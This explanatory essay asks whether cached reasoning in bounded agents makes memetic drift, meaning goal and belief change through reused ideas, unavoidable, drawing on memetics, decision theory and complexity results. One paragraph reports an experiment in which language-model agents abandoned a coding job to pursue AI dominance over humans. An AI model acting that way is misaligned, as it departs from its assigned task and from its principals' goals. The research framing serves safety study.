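# Whether bounded rationality and cached reasoning make memetic drift unavoidable

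## The argument and the terms it uses

Memetic drift is lasting change in an agent's beliefs or sub-goals caused by copying and reusing ideas rather than by evidence and what the agent ultimately wants. The concept draws on memetics, which treats ideas as things people copy and that spread at different rates, and on the study of bounded rationality, which concerns how to reason well when reasoning takes time and effort. Writers on AI safety have asked whether a superintelligence, a machine mind far more capable than any person, would be subject to memetic drift. Some argue that it would be, however capable it became, because no finite reasoner can work everything out afresh, so any such reasoner must rely largely on stored answers. Others reply that a capable enough agent would recheck whatever mattered.

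Suppose a city puts a planning agent in charge of its water supply for fifty years. The agent wants everyone in the city to have safe water. In its second year it spends a week of computing on the reservoirs, concludes that it should keep the northern one at least four-fifths full, and stores that conclusion. After that it looks the figure up, because it cannot spend a week on the question every morning. Its plans for pumping, repairs and drought all depend on the figure. In the ninth year the city opens a pipeline from a lake and the northern reservoir hardly matters any more, but nothing prompts the agent to redo the calculation. By the twentieth year it has stored several hundred notes derived from that one. One very short note among them, "stored water is always worth having", comes up in nearly every search because it fits nearly every problem.

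This might only waste a little of the city's electricity, or the store might fill up over the years with notes of the same kind, or the agent might end up building reservoirs with money that should have gone to replacing lead pipes. A good argument for expecting wasted electricity may give no reason to expect the agent to misspend the money for the pipes.

### Goals, limits and stored answers

Safe water is the agent's terminal goal, something it wants for its own sake. A full northern reservoir is a sub-goal (many authors write "instrumental goal"), which the agent pursues only because it expects a full reservoir to help provide safe water. People have both kinds of goal. For example, a man visits his mother on Sundays because he likes to see her, and he keeps an old car running so that he can get there. If a railway opened between their towns, he would no longer need the car, though he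 might well keep paying for it out of habit.

A bounded agent has limited computing power, memory and time. Every actual agent is bounded. A shopper with ten minutes before closing time, for example, may take the usual coffee instead of comparing forty kinds, and this is not irrational. In a conversation for the website Edge, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths described his work on how rational agents should act with limited cognitive resources, which he calls resource rationality. He related it to "bounded optimality", an idea that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed for AI. The standard in both is roughly the best that an agent can do with the machinery it has, which may well include taking the usual coffee. To escape the argument, a superintelligence would therefore need the resources to do enough checking, not just cleverness.

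A cached conclusion is a belief, sub-goal, plan or rule that an agent stores and reuses without working it out again, as when someone takes their usual coffee. Re-derivation means working it out anew from the evidence and the terminal goals. In *Cached Thoughts*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that human brains must rely heavily on caching because most neurons fire only ten to twenty times a second, and he guessed that most human cognition consists of looking answers up. He described a man whose neighbour had told him that he could remove a chimney by knocking out the fireplace, waiting for the bricks to drop, knocking those out, and repeating this until nothing was left. Years later, the man wanted to remove his own chimney, remembered the advice and followed it, with bad results. Yudkowsky suspected that the man would have examined the idea more carefully if he had thought of it himself.

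The chimney advice was bad from the start. The water agent's figure was right when the agent computed it but later went stale, meaning that a fresh computation would no longer give it. LessWrong Wiki's *Cached thought* explains that caching saves computation but uses some memory and risks keeping a belief long after the evidence has turned against it. A single note can be false or stale without ever being copied. Memes become relevant when we ask why some notes multiply.

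### Memes

A meme is an idea that people or machines copy, that varies, and that can become more common because it copies well. Dawkins (1976) coined the word in *Memes*, the eleventh chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, and gave tunes, catch-phrases and ways of building arches as examples. He pointed out that a custom need not benefit the people who practise it or their genes, although biologists had usually looked for such a benefit when they tried to explain one. A cultural trait may have evolved as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself". He added that talk of selfish genes and memes is a figure of speech for blind selection.

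Dawkins's most useful example is in a note to the 1989 edition. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", yet almost everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that when nineteen people sing the right words and one sings the wrong ones, the *s* and *k* in "sake" carry across the room, and a child who does not know the song picks them up. The child is trying to get the words right and has no preference for the wrong version. This is a conjecture, which Dawkins proposed testing by having a few people sing "God saves our gracious Queen". But it has the structure that the argument about bounded agents requires, because the variant spreads through its audibility, which has nothing to do with whether the words are correct.

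Dawkins also tied the competition between memes to scarcity. Computer centres in the 1970s rationed computing time and storage among their users, and he thought human brains were limited in the same way, so that attention given to one idea is taken from others. This scarcity connects memes to bounded rationality, since an agent with unlimited time and memory would have nothing to ration. In TIME's *The Selfish Meme* (1999), he added that memes leap between minds and also "thrive, multiply and compete within our minds". The water agent works alone, so the argument about it depends on this competition within a single mind.

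He was not sure that human culture meets the conditions for Darwinian evolution, and he admitted that his argument was shaky on copying-fidelity, because people change an idea nearly every time they pass it on. The worry about fidelity is weaker for a machine, because its notes are copied exactly unless something rewrites them.

### From human memes to machine memes

In *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) raised the question for artificial minds. He sketched a view on which memes are to humans as sailors are to ships. One can predict where a sailing ship will go by finding out whether merchants, pirates or soldiers crew it. The size of the hold helps explain why a ship has the crew it has, but only partly, because soldiers may sail a ship with a large hold. On this view, the memes in a person's head would predict behaviour better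 than genes, nutrition or age.

Kokotajlo described what would follow if this held for AI. A system's goal would normally differ from the one its makers intended. The system might have no stable goal at all, because its goal would depend on the memes it held at the time, and those would change with whatever it encountered next. The memes it met after release would be very different from those in training. Success in shaping a system too simple to host complex memes might also not carry over to one that could host them. All of this depends on the premise holding for AI. Donald Hobson objected in the comments that getting from highly memetic humans to highly memetic machines requires a further argument, and Kokotajlo answered that he was only raising the possibility and asking what would follow.

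Two years later Kokotajlo coached Harriet Farlow, Nate Rush and Claudio Ceruti at the AI Safety Camp, and the team published three posts on LessWrong on 31 May and 1 June 2022. They started from a distinction already common in AI safety between the base objective, which training selects for, and the mesa-objective, which the trained system comes to pursue. They added a "memetic objective", the replication of the ideas that the system carries. In the human analogy, genetic reproduction is the base objective and people's own aims are the mesa-objective. A religion can spread in ways that serve reproduction, such as discouraging contraception, or in ways that work against it, such as requiring its clergy to be celibate.

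In one of the team's models, an agent holds a growing set of policies, and a selector outside its control decides which one runs. The policy that runs determines what the agent sees and therefore which policies it learns next, so its behaviour depends on its history. An agent with exactly the right goals could then behave badly because of the policies it happened to encounter. But the model assumes that the agent doesn't choose its policy, and whether a capable agent would lose that choice is the point in dispute. Ceruti (2022), in *Machines vs Memes Part 3*, accepted that selection can act inside a single agent, which may find some ideas easier to recall than others, but held that ideas reproduce only where agents imitate one another. On that view, the lone water agent's notes are not fully memes, though they could still mislead it.

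"Memetic drift" also has a narrower meaning. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, uses the term only for change through chance in copying, where no variant has an advantage. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) follows that usage. The wider sense covers both this neutral drift and reuse-based selection, in which some cached conclusions become more common because the agent retrieves and copies them more often.

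### Five premises

Step by step, the argument that a single bounded agent cannot avoid memetic drift runs as follows.

1. Full re-derivation is unaffordable. The agent cannot work out every belief and sub-goal again each time it needs one.
2. So the agent caches conclusions and acts on them.
3. Cached conclusions vary, and the agent reuses some of them more than others.
4. The rate of reuse depends partly on traits other than truth and usefulness, such as brevity, ease of recall, or a wording that matches many searches.
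5. Correction cannot remove the effect. Whatever checking the agent can afford, conclusions that spread through those other traits stay and shape what it does.

Few people would deny that reasoning uses limited resources, but it doesn't automatically follow that agents will cache their conclusions. An agent without the resources for a full calculation could run a quick, rough one each time and store nothing. The argument holds only if storing conclusions is the better option often enough for the agent to accumulate many of them.

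The argument is memetic because of its claim about traits other than truth and usefulness. In the water agent's case, the note about stored water dominates the searches because it is short and general. But brevity and generality are often good signs in a rule. A rule that applies to many cases has had many chances to fail, and an agent that favours such rules may do well most of the time. The damage depends on how much ease of reuse differs from usefulness, which the word "partly" leaves open. Neutral drift does not depend on the claim. If the agent has room for a fixed number of notes and copies them at random, some lines die out and others take over by chance.

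The argument depends mostly on how much correction is possible. An agent that cannot recheck everything may still be able to recheck enough. A commenter on *Cached Thoughts* did the arithmetic: if a hundred people each re-derive ten beliefs, and one result in a hundred differs from the stored answer, they have rechecked a thousand beliefs and have only ten corrections to share. A single agent could do something similar by audit, which means re-deriving or checking a sample of its cached conclusions and removing those that fail. It could also choose the sample well. For example, a rule to re-derive every year any note that more than fifty plans depend on would probably have caught the reservoir figure soon after the pipeline opened.

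A defender of the argument can fairly answer that the standing order and the agent's sense of which notes matter are both cached conclusions, and that a note that has spread widely enough may have influenced both. But this only shows how correction could fail, and the premise is that it must fail.

### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

Calling memetic drift "unavoidable" can mean three different claims. The weakest, which doesn't involve copying or selection, is that a bounded agent always holds some cached errors. This is close to certain in a changing world because some time passes between a change and the agent's next check, just as any large library has a few out-of-date books.

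A stronger claim is that the errors which reuse favours accumulate. Here it matters what one counts. If the store grows tenfold and the errors in it grow tenfold too, the proportion has not moved. Some simple bookkeeping helps with the rest. Let $E$ be the number of such errors in the store. Each month $a$ new ones arise, reuse adds copies at a rate $r$, and checking removes a fraction $c$, so the monthly change is

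$$\Delta E = a + rE - cE.$$

If $c$ is larger than $r$, the errors level off at $a/(c-r)$. With twenty new errors a month ($a = 20$), copying at 3% ($r = 0.03$) and removal at 5% ($c = 0.05$), they level off at a thousand. If $r$ is larger than $c$, the errors multiply until there is no room for more. A plateau, even at a thousand errors, is a different prediction from runaway accumulation, which is unavoidable only if copying outpaces removal at every level of checking the agent can manage.

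The strongest claim is that accumulated errors change what the agent pursues. This could happen even if the wording of its terminal goal stays the same. For example, the water agent could still describe its purpose as safe water while spending its budget on reservoirs. But errors can also accumulate without changing what the agent pursues, because they may concern small matters, cancel out, or cause failures that expose them before they affect a large decision.

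Evidence that bounded agents hold false or stale conclusions is therefore not evidence that their pursuits will drift. The chimney story is about one bad stored answer, and the man's aims did not change. "Auld Lang Syne" is a better case, since if Dawkins is right, an error has spread to nearly everyone because it is easy to hear. But that error has not changed what people want on New Year's Eve.

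Copying ideas can change what agents pursue, as an experiment in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers tried to make ideas spread between language-model agents through messages and memory files. In one run, a team of agents abandoned a coding job to work for the dominance of AI over humans, and recorded in their memory files that they belonged to a "sovereign network". But the researchers had bred these ideas for contagiousness, the ideas passed between agents rather than within one, and some of the models compared, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were immune to this one. A brief warning in an agent's instructions also gave almost total protection. This is evidence against drift being unavoidable for ideas of this kind, though a warning about contagious ideas might do much less against a note that the agent wrote itself and has no reason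 to suspect.

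## What recomputing every conclusion would involve

A note such as "stored water is always worth having" can multiply only in an agent that keeps notes. The simplest argument against memetic drift therefore starts from an agent that keeps none and works out what to do from its terminal goals every time it acts. Ideas could not accumulate in such an agent, and the more closely a real agent resembled it, the less they could accumulate there.

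### Deciding without sub-goals

Yudkowsky described an agent of this kind in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). He began with a person who is about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The person puts the car keys away and orders a chocolate pizza. Yudkowsky had rarely seen people lose track of their own plans, and he thought they became confused mainly when they began to theorise about goals.

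His formal version has four elements: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function and a conditional probability function. The utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The conditional probability function gives the chance of each outcome after each action. From these the agent computes the expected utility of every action $a$,

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

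and takes the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, someone's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, and her chance of surviving is 90% with penicillin and 30% without it. The expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so the agent gives her the penicillin.

This calculation contains no sub-goals. The agent has no stored goal of giving penicillin, so if it learned that penicillin would kill the patient, its choice would change as soon as its probabilities did. Similarly, suppose that in its third year the water agent gives the city a 95% chance of safe water if it keeps the northern reservoir full, and 80% if it lets the level fall and spends the money on pipes. It keeps the reservoir full. Once the lake pipeline opens, the same calculation gives 95% for keeping the reservoir full and 97% for spending the money on pipes. The agent switches to pipes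 because it has no stored goal of keeping the reservoir full.

Sub-goals become useful again when the planner needs to save effort. If a state nearly always leads to what the agent wants, however it is reached, the agent can aim for that state first and work out how to reach it afterwards. For example, someone who wants to go to the supermarket can first aim to be in the car. This doesn't work for every way of getting into the car, since tearing off the door with a steam shovel would ruin the trip. Yudkowsky concluded that a sub-goal is purely an aid to computation, which the agent should discard wherever achieving it would not lead to what the agent wants. He warned that people who forget this may come to think that sub-goals have "some strange life of their own".

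People who expect memetic drift think that sub-goals can become somewhat independent of the goals they serve. Yudkowsky's account shows that this would be a mistake, but an agent can avoid it only by noticing when a regularity has failed, which the water agent didn't do. The formal version avoids the problem by assuming that the agent has a complete, up-to-date table of probabilities and can run through every possible action. Yudkowsky acknowledged that real decisions can't work like this. If each "action" is a sequence of steps, the number of actions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, and a practical planner has to rule out large groups of them at once, such as every plan that begins with shooting oneself in the foot.

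### Whether optimisation would remove the errors

A powerful agent might not need to recompute everything if something reliably removed its mistakes. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a reference website about mathematics and AI, gives a reason to expect this. The article defines an agent as coherent if its beliefs and preferences fit together well enough for it to count as maximising some expected utility. Incoherent agents lose things they value. For example, an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and that will pay $50 for a taxi to the place it prefers, can spend $150 on three rides and end up where it started.

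In a less obvious example, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person holds the 10% gamble and pays a penny to switch to the 9% one. Two ten-sided dice decide the result, and the first roll leaves a choice between the certain million and the 90% chance. The person now pays another penny to switch back, returning to the original gamble two pennies poorer.

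According to Arbital, anything that optimises the agent, whether a training process, a programmer or the agent itself, will tend to eliminate losses like these. This doesn't require valuing coherence for its own sake, because the wasted money is reason enough. On this account, people should therefore not be able to predict specific, large incoherences in a very advanced agent, since the agent can work out anything a person can work out with little effort. This is a strong objection to any account of how a particular meme would mislead such an agent. If we can foresee that a short, catchy note will make the water agent overspend on reservoirs, a much cleverer agent can presumably foresee it too and delete the note.

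The article concedes that perfect coherence takes too much computation for a bounded agent. Suppose a mathematician gives a theorem a 30% chance of being true. When then asked for the chance that both the theorem and a certain lemma are true, the mathematician, who hadn't thought of the lemma, sees how it would help prove the theorem and answers 40%. The answers are inconsistent, because two statements can't be more likely to both be true than one of them is alone. But to avoid this, the mathematician would have had to think of every useful lemma beforehand. According to the article, there may also be a predictable kind of incoherence that does the agent no damage and so isn't worth even a little computation to remove.

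That second concession matters here because a meme could survive in a capable agent if removing it would use more resources than keeping it. Predicting a particular error is also different from predicting that some errors will occur. An auditor may be sure that a large company's accounts contain mistakes without being able to point to one. The Arbital argument counts against predicting particular errors, but someone who expects memetic drift only needs to predict that there will be some.

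A stale conclusion can also be coherent with an agent's other beliefs. Before the water agent hears of the pipeline, its beliefs about the reservoir can be perfectly consistent with each other and all be out of date. Once its memory includes a record of the pipeline, that record conflicts with the old beliefs, but the agent has to compare them to discover this. Worse, an agent that had come to want full reservoirs for their own sake could be entirely coherent, so optimising for coherence alone would give it no reason to return to the goal of safe water.

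The philosopher Adam Bales examined a version of the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and doubted that immunity to such losses would be worth the effort. A preference that would lose money in some sequence of trades does no harm if nobody ever offers those trades. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. For example, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because the circles rarely cause trouble or because voting has other advantages. The effort of removing every incoherence could also go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better.

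Bales and the AI researcher Richard Ngo have also objected that "maximising expected utility" excludes no behaviour at all. The agent in the taxi, for example, could simply like going round in circles. One answer is to count two outcomes as different only if the difference might matter to a designer, a training process or some other optimiser. The objection is weaker for the water agent, because we know its terminal goal and can count wasted reservoirs as a loss without any general theory of preference. After these criticisms, the Arbital argument still supports roughly the claim that Bales was prepared to accept, which is that optimisation pushes agents towards coherence, most of all in situations they are likely to meet and where mistakes would be serious.

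The pseudonymous writer DragonGod made a more radical criticism in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), arguing that powerful agents are unlikely to have fixed terminal goals. Fear, play and friendship helped animals to survive and reproduce, so they were sub-goals from the standpoint of natural selection. Yet mammals seem to value them for their own sake. This is good evidence that an optimising process can turn its sub-goals into the terminal goals of what it produces. It is weaker evidence about a single agent's stored conclusions, because natural selection could not give mammals a record of what friendship was for, whereas an agent can record its reasons.

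One commenter on the post replied that agents tend to resolve their explicit incoherences over time, at least about what they currently care about most, and can do so without becoming utility maximisers. Another pointed out that a designer could always wrap a mind in a loop that evaluates plans against a fixed goal, but called the result inefficient. The degree of inefficiency depends on how hard the plans are to evaluate.

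### What the hardness theorems imply

Yudkowsky's formal agent gets its probabilities and searches through possible actions without using any computation. These two tasks correspond to problems that computer scientists have studied closely.

Forty yes-or-no facts about a city's water can combine in about a trillion ways, far too many to list in a table of probabilities. A Bayesian network is a compact substitute that uses a diagram to show which facts directly influence which others. For example, rainfall influences the river, and the river influences the reservoirs. Each point in the diagram has its own small table of probabilities. Inference means using the network to answer a question, such as how likely a shortage is after a dry spring. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks*, Cooper (1990) proved that exact inference is NP-hard.

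P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check within such a time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gave the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer has only 44,850 pairs to check, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for solving all of them.

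Cooper's theorem therefore implies that if P and NP differ, no method of inference is both fast and exactly right on every network. It doesn't imply that any particular network is hard. Standard methods give exact answers quickly when only one path of influence connects any two facts, as in a family tree without intermarriage.

Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks is NP-Hard*, extended the result to approximate answers. An agent that always answers "50%" is never wrong by more than 50 percentage points. Dagum and Luby showed that guaranteeing anything better on every network is also NP-hard once there is evidence to take into account. This result, too, depends largely on requiring the guarantee for every network. The same two researchers later found a fast randomised method for networks that contain no probabilities close to zero, provided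 the agent has only a few observations.

Finding a plan is harder still. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied problems in which a planner must reach a given combination of facts using actions that switch facts on and off. Deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Plans can also be enormous. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The puzzle takes a few lines to describe, but the shortest solution for 64 discs has about 18 billion billion moves. Bylander found that only severe restrictions on the actions guaranteed fast planning. Actual cities may well satisfy some of these restrictions, or have other structure that helps.

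All this depends on P and NP being different, which nobody has proved. Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026 that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote that he was 96% confident that they differ. He had just raised this from 95% because Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. Even if P equals NP, the planning result might survive, since PSPACE-complete problems could still be hard.

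One common description of these results is now wrong. Writers often say that NP-hard problems "need exponential time". The exponential time hypothesis made this precise for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a long list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches. It held that the time for $n$ switches grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent proportional to

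$$n \cdot \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}.$$

The fraction tends to zero as $n$ grows, which refutes the hypothesis, but it falls extremely slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 for a million switches and still 0.36 for $10^{100}$, not counting a constant factor that the formula omits. Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that almost nobody would feel immediate consequences. The result doesn't yet let a bounded agent recheck its conclusions any faster, but it is a reason not to treat today's best methods as the limit of what a superintelligence could find.

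### Ten options and sixty steps

Physics limits how many operations a computer can perform per second, whatever algorithm it runs. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation*, Lloyd (2000) used quantum mechanics to derive this limit as $2E/\pi\hbar$, where $E$ is the energy available for computing and $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. A one-kilogram computer that devoted all the energy in its mass to computing could perform about $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second, though nobody knows how to build anything like it.

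Suppose the water agent chooses among ten pumping schedules each month and wants the best plan for the next five years. Ten options at each of 60 steps make $10^{60}$ plans. If judging a plan took a single operation, the ultimate one-kilogram computer would need

$$\frac{10^{60}}{5.4 \times 10^{50}} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 59 years. By then the five years would be long over. Twenty more months would multiply the time by $10^{20}$, to more than 400 billion times the present age of the universe. More hardware helps surprisingly little. A computer with the mass of the whole Earth could, in the same 59 years, plan only about 25 months further ahead.

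Numbers like these apply to one inefficient method, and recomputation can take far fewer steps. Suppose the past affects the future only through the reservoir's level, and a thousand levels are enough to describe it. The agent can start with the last month and find the best schedule for each level, then do the same for the month before, using the results it already has. This takes 60 × 1,000 × 10 steps, or 600,000, which a phone could finish in well under a second. The method is practical only when the situation has a short description. If the plan depends on whether each of 60 valves and pumps is working, there are over a billion billion situations to consider each month, and the agent again faces the kind of problem that Bylander studied.

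This shortcut also depends on storing answers, since the agent looks up what it has already worked out for later months. Without any storage, even modest reasoning takes a lot of computation. If a conclusion rests on three others, each of those on three more, and so on for twenty levels, an agent that derives every conclusion afresh wherever it appears will carry out about 3.5 billion derivations at the bottom level. Many of these may repeat the same few hundred conclusions. An agent that remembers each conclusion until the calculation ends has to derive it only once and can then clear its memory, so it can use some caching without keeping long-lived notes.

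*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, makes a broader claim. It argues that reasoning takes a sequence of steps, and that an intelligent system can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has, as people do when they multiply large numbers using a table they memorised as children. The post doesn't prove that learning has such a limit. Its author admits that famous hard problems are an imperfect analogy, because nobody has defined a task like "discover gravity" precisely enough to count the steps. The multiplication table also shows that a stored conclusion can stay correct permanently, in which case recomputing it would not prevent any errors.

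### Easier cases and rougher answers

The hardness theorems concern the worst cases, which may be rare. The best evidence for this is how often people solve enormous instances of hard problems. One such problem is finding the shortest round trip through a list of places. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. The number of possible tours has about 99,000 digits, while $10^{60}$ has 61. In May 2004, researchers proved that no tour was shorter than Helsgaun's, using the equivalent of about 85 years of work on one computer. Their methods made this feasible by excluding vast numbers of tours without checking each one.

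So a large search or an NP-hard problem doesn't show that a superintelligence couldn't redo a calculation. Fortnow similarly observed that P and NP could be different even though existing programs handle the problems people care about perfectly well. The water agent in our example finished its original calculation in a week. In general, an agent that reached a conclusion by reasoning was able to do that reasoning at least once. Doing it again may be harder if the world has grown more complicated, or easier if the agent has improved. Most cached conclusions, then, are hard to re-derive because there are too many of them and the agent uses them too often. The theorems matter more for conclusions that the agent never derived properly, such as the advice about the chimney.

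Accepting approximate answers reduces the computation further. By June 2003, researchers knew that no tour of Sweden could be more than 69 units shorter than Helsgaun's, which was 855,597 units long. That difference of less than 0.01% would have been small enough for a delivery company, but the researchers spent nearly another year closing that gap. Bales gave two similar replies to the objection that maximising expected utility is intractable. An agent can describe the world more coarsely, which makes the calculation manageable but loses detail, or it can use a process that only approximates the ideal.

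Guaranteed approximations also have limits. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explained in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, guaranteeing even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods do is NP-hard for a whole range of optimisation problems. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two camps so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method guarantees about 88% of the maximum possible number of links between the camps. But that guarantee has to hold for every network, and an agent may do much better on the particular network it faces.

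Rough answers have an advantage in the argument about memes, because an agent that makes a fresh estimate each time has no old answer to copy. Suppose the water agent spends ten minutes each morning estimating the right reservoir level, and is often off by a tenth. Monday's error would not affect Tuesday's, and the estimates would start to fall within days of the pipeline's opening. The stored figure was far more accurate than these estimates would be in the second year, but far less accurate in the twentieth. The agent would still keep its method of estimation, so any bias in the method towards full reservoirs would recur every morning.

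### Rechecking some of the conclusions

An agent that recomputes its conclusions can follow at least three policies, which require very different amounts of computation. It can re-derive a conclusion every time it uses it, at fixed intervals, or when something happens that makes the old answer doubtful. The comparison below applies each policy to the reservoir figure, which takes a week to compute and which the agent uses every morning for fifty years.

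| When the agent re-derives the figure | Computing time over fifty years | How long a stale figure could last |
|---|---|---|
| At every use | about 350 years | about a week |
| Once a year | about 50 weeks | about a year |
| On demand, with three relevant events | about 3 weeks | about a week if the agent recognises the event, otherwise indefinitely |

Re-deriving the figure at every use would occupy seven computers full-time, and this is only one of the agent's conclusions. The agent clearly has enough computing power to re-derive it yearly, though the best interval depends on how fast the world changes and how much harm a mistake does. Re-derivation on demand takes the least computation and comes closest to Yudkowsky's ideal, in which a sub-goal changes together with the beliefs that support it. But the agent must recognise that the opening of a pipeline bears on a figure it computed seven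 years earlier. It may have no way of knowing this if it stored the figure without the reasons for it. Checking an old answer can also take much less computation than deriving it again, so all three policies could require less than the table shows.

An agent with a large store of cached conclusions would not have time to re-derive them all even once a year. Suppose it has 100,000 conclusions that take an hour each to re-derive. A year has 8,760 hours, so the agent would get through fewer than 9% of them if it did nothing else, and only 876 if it set aside a tenth of its time. It could still audit the important ones. Most of the 100,000 may concern minor details such as the colour of a valve cover, and the agent may be quite safe if the 876 include those on which the largest decisions depend.

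How well this works depends on what the unimportant conclusions do together. Let $k$ be the cost of re-deriving one conclusion, and suppose that every year the agent re-derives each conclusion whose expected harm is greater than $k$. Everything it leaves alone then does expected harm of at most $k$. With $N$ conclusions in the store, the total expected harm from those it leaves alone is at most

$$N \times k,$$

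which is what it would cost to re-derive the entire store. In our example that is 100,000 hours' worth of harm a year, more than eleven times all the computing the agent can do. The true figure could be far smaller, because most of the conclusions may be correct and many of the errors trivial. But an agent can follow a perfectly sensible rule about which conclusions to check and still, in principle, lose a great deal to errors that were never worth fixing one at a time.

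The calculation assumes that the agent estimates the harm correctly and that the harms simply add up. Both assumptions could fail for the water agent. Several hundred of its notes come from one stale figure, and each may look harmless while together they commit the city to another reservoir. A single week of computing could expose them all, and the agent would see that the check is well worth that time if it considered the notes as a group, but it might never run the check if it considered them one by one.

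## When reusing a conclusion is cheaper than deriving it again

An agent may be right to leave most of its conclusions unchecked. This depends on how much effort a check takes, how often conclusions become outdated, and how much harm an outdated one does. It also depends on what the agent has stored, because different forms of caching fail in different ways.

### Four ways to store an answer

The simplest cache is a lookup table. The agent works out an answer, stores it under the question, and returns it whenever the same question comes up. Programmers call this memoising. It saves work because, as *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (2025) explains, a computer that has just received a request is likely to receive it again soon. The agent can also delete a stale entry without affecting the others. But a table only answers questions that someone has asked before. If the water agent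 has stored the right reservoir level for a dry April, it still has to work out the level for a dry May. Some caches for language models also return a stored response when a new request is similar enough in meaning. This saves more work, but sometimes the stored response will answer a slightly different question.

Amortised inference means doing a computation once, usually to train a fast approximate answerer, and using the result many times. The answerer is typically a neural network, a program with many adjustable values called parameters. The agent adjusts them until the network does well on a large set of example problems, then runs the network once for each new question. Suppose a slow calculation costs $1,000, running the network costs $1, and training it costs $1 million. The training pays for itself after about a thousand questions. Unlike a table, the network can also answer questions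 that were not among its examples, so it may do well on a dry May after training on April and June.

This makes the agent less accurate. *Everything Is Prediction* contrasts amortised inference with "per-instance" inference, which solves every problem afresh. The amortisation gap is the extra error from using one shared set of parameters. Dasgupta argues in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality* that an agent with unlimited resources would do best to treat each question separately, but that limited resources force an agent to share parameters between questions, so the answer to one affects the answers to others. Dasgupta also points out that errors are likely when a question is unlike those the agent has met before. Once the pipeline opens, every question about the northern reservoir is of that kind for the water agent. The network is also harder to correct than a table, because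 it has no single entry to delete and retraining it on one question can change its answers to others.

An agent can combine the two methods. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes a system that answers quickly by amortised inference, then refines the answer by slower computation if the situation is new or ambiguous, or if accuracy matters a great deal. People who say that a capable agent would recheck whatever matters have something similar in mind, but this approach requires the agent to notice that the situation is new.

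A learned value estimate is a special case of amortised inference in which the agent stores how good a situation is. The water agent might have learned to give full reservoirs a value of 0.95 and half-full ones 0.80. Instead of simulating the next fifty years, it can then look one month ahead and choose whichever action leads to the highest value. Planning this way takes much less computation, but it also comes closer than the other forms to turning a sub-goal into something the agent pursues for its own sake, because the agent steers towards full reservoirs using a number that doesn't include why they were good.

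The agent can also store a compiled plan or rule, which is a sequence of steps with some details left blank. After its first drought, the water agent might keep a plan to restrict garden watering, then draw on the largest reservoir, then ask a neighbouring city for help. In the next drought, it fills in the reservoir and the city and follows the steps. Any step can go stale, for instance if the neighbouring city now has no water to spare.

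### How often to derive a conclusion again

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how an agent might weigh re-deriving a conclusion against reusing it. Suppose the agent re-derives the conclusion once every $k$ uses and looks it up the other $k-1$ times. If deriving it takes effort $C$ and looking it up takes effort $c$, the average effort per use is $(C-c)/k + c$.

Between one use and the next, the conclusion goes stale with a small probability $h$. The chance that it is stale is zero just after the agent has derived it, about $h$ at the next use, $2h$ at the one after, and so on up to $(k-1)h$. The average is $h(k-1)/2$. If acting on a stale answer costs $L$ each time, the total cost per use is about

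$$\frac{C-c}{k} + c + \frac{Lh(k-1)}{2}.$$

A longer interval saves on derivation but increases the harm from stale answers. The total is lowest when

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2(C-c)}{Lh}}.$$

Suppose deriving a conclusion costs 1,000 dollars, looking it up costs one dollar, and using a stale answer costs 5,000 dollars. If the conclusion goes stale once in 10,000 uses, it is best to derive it again about every 63 uses. The last column of the table shows the costs if computing were 100 times cheaper, which would reduce $C$ to ten dollars and $c$ to one cent.

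| Uses between derivations | Share of uses that are stale | Cost per use (dollars) | Cost per use with computing 100 times cheaper |
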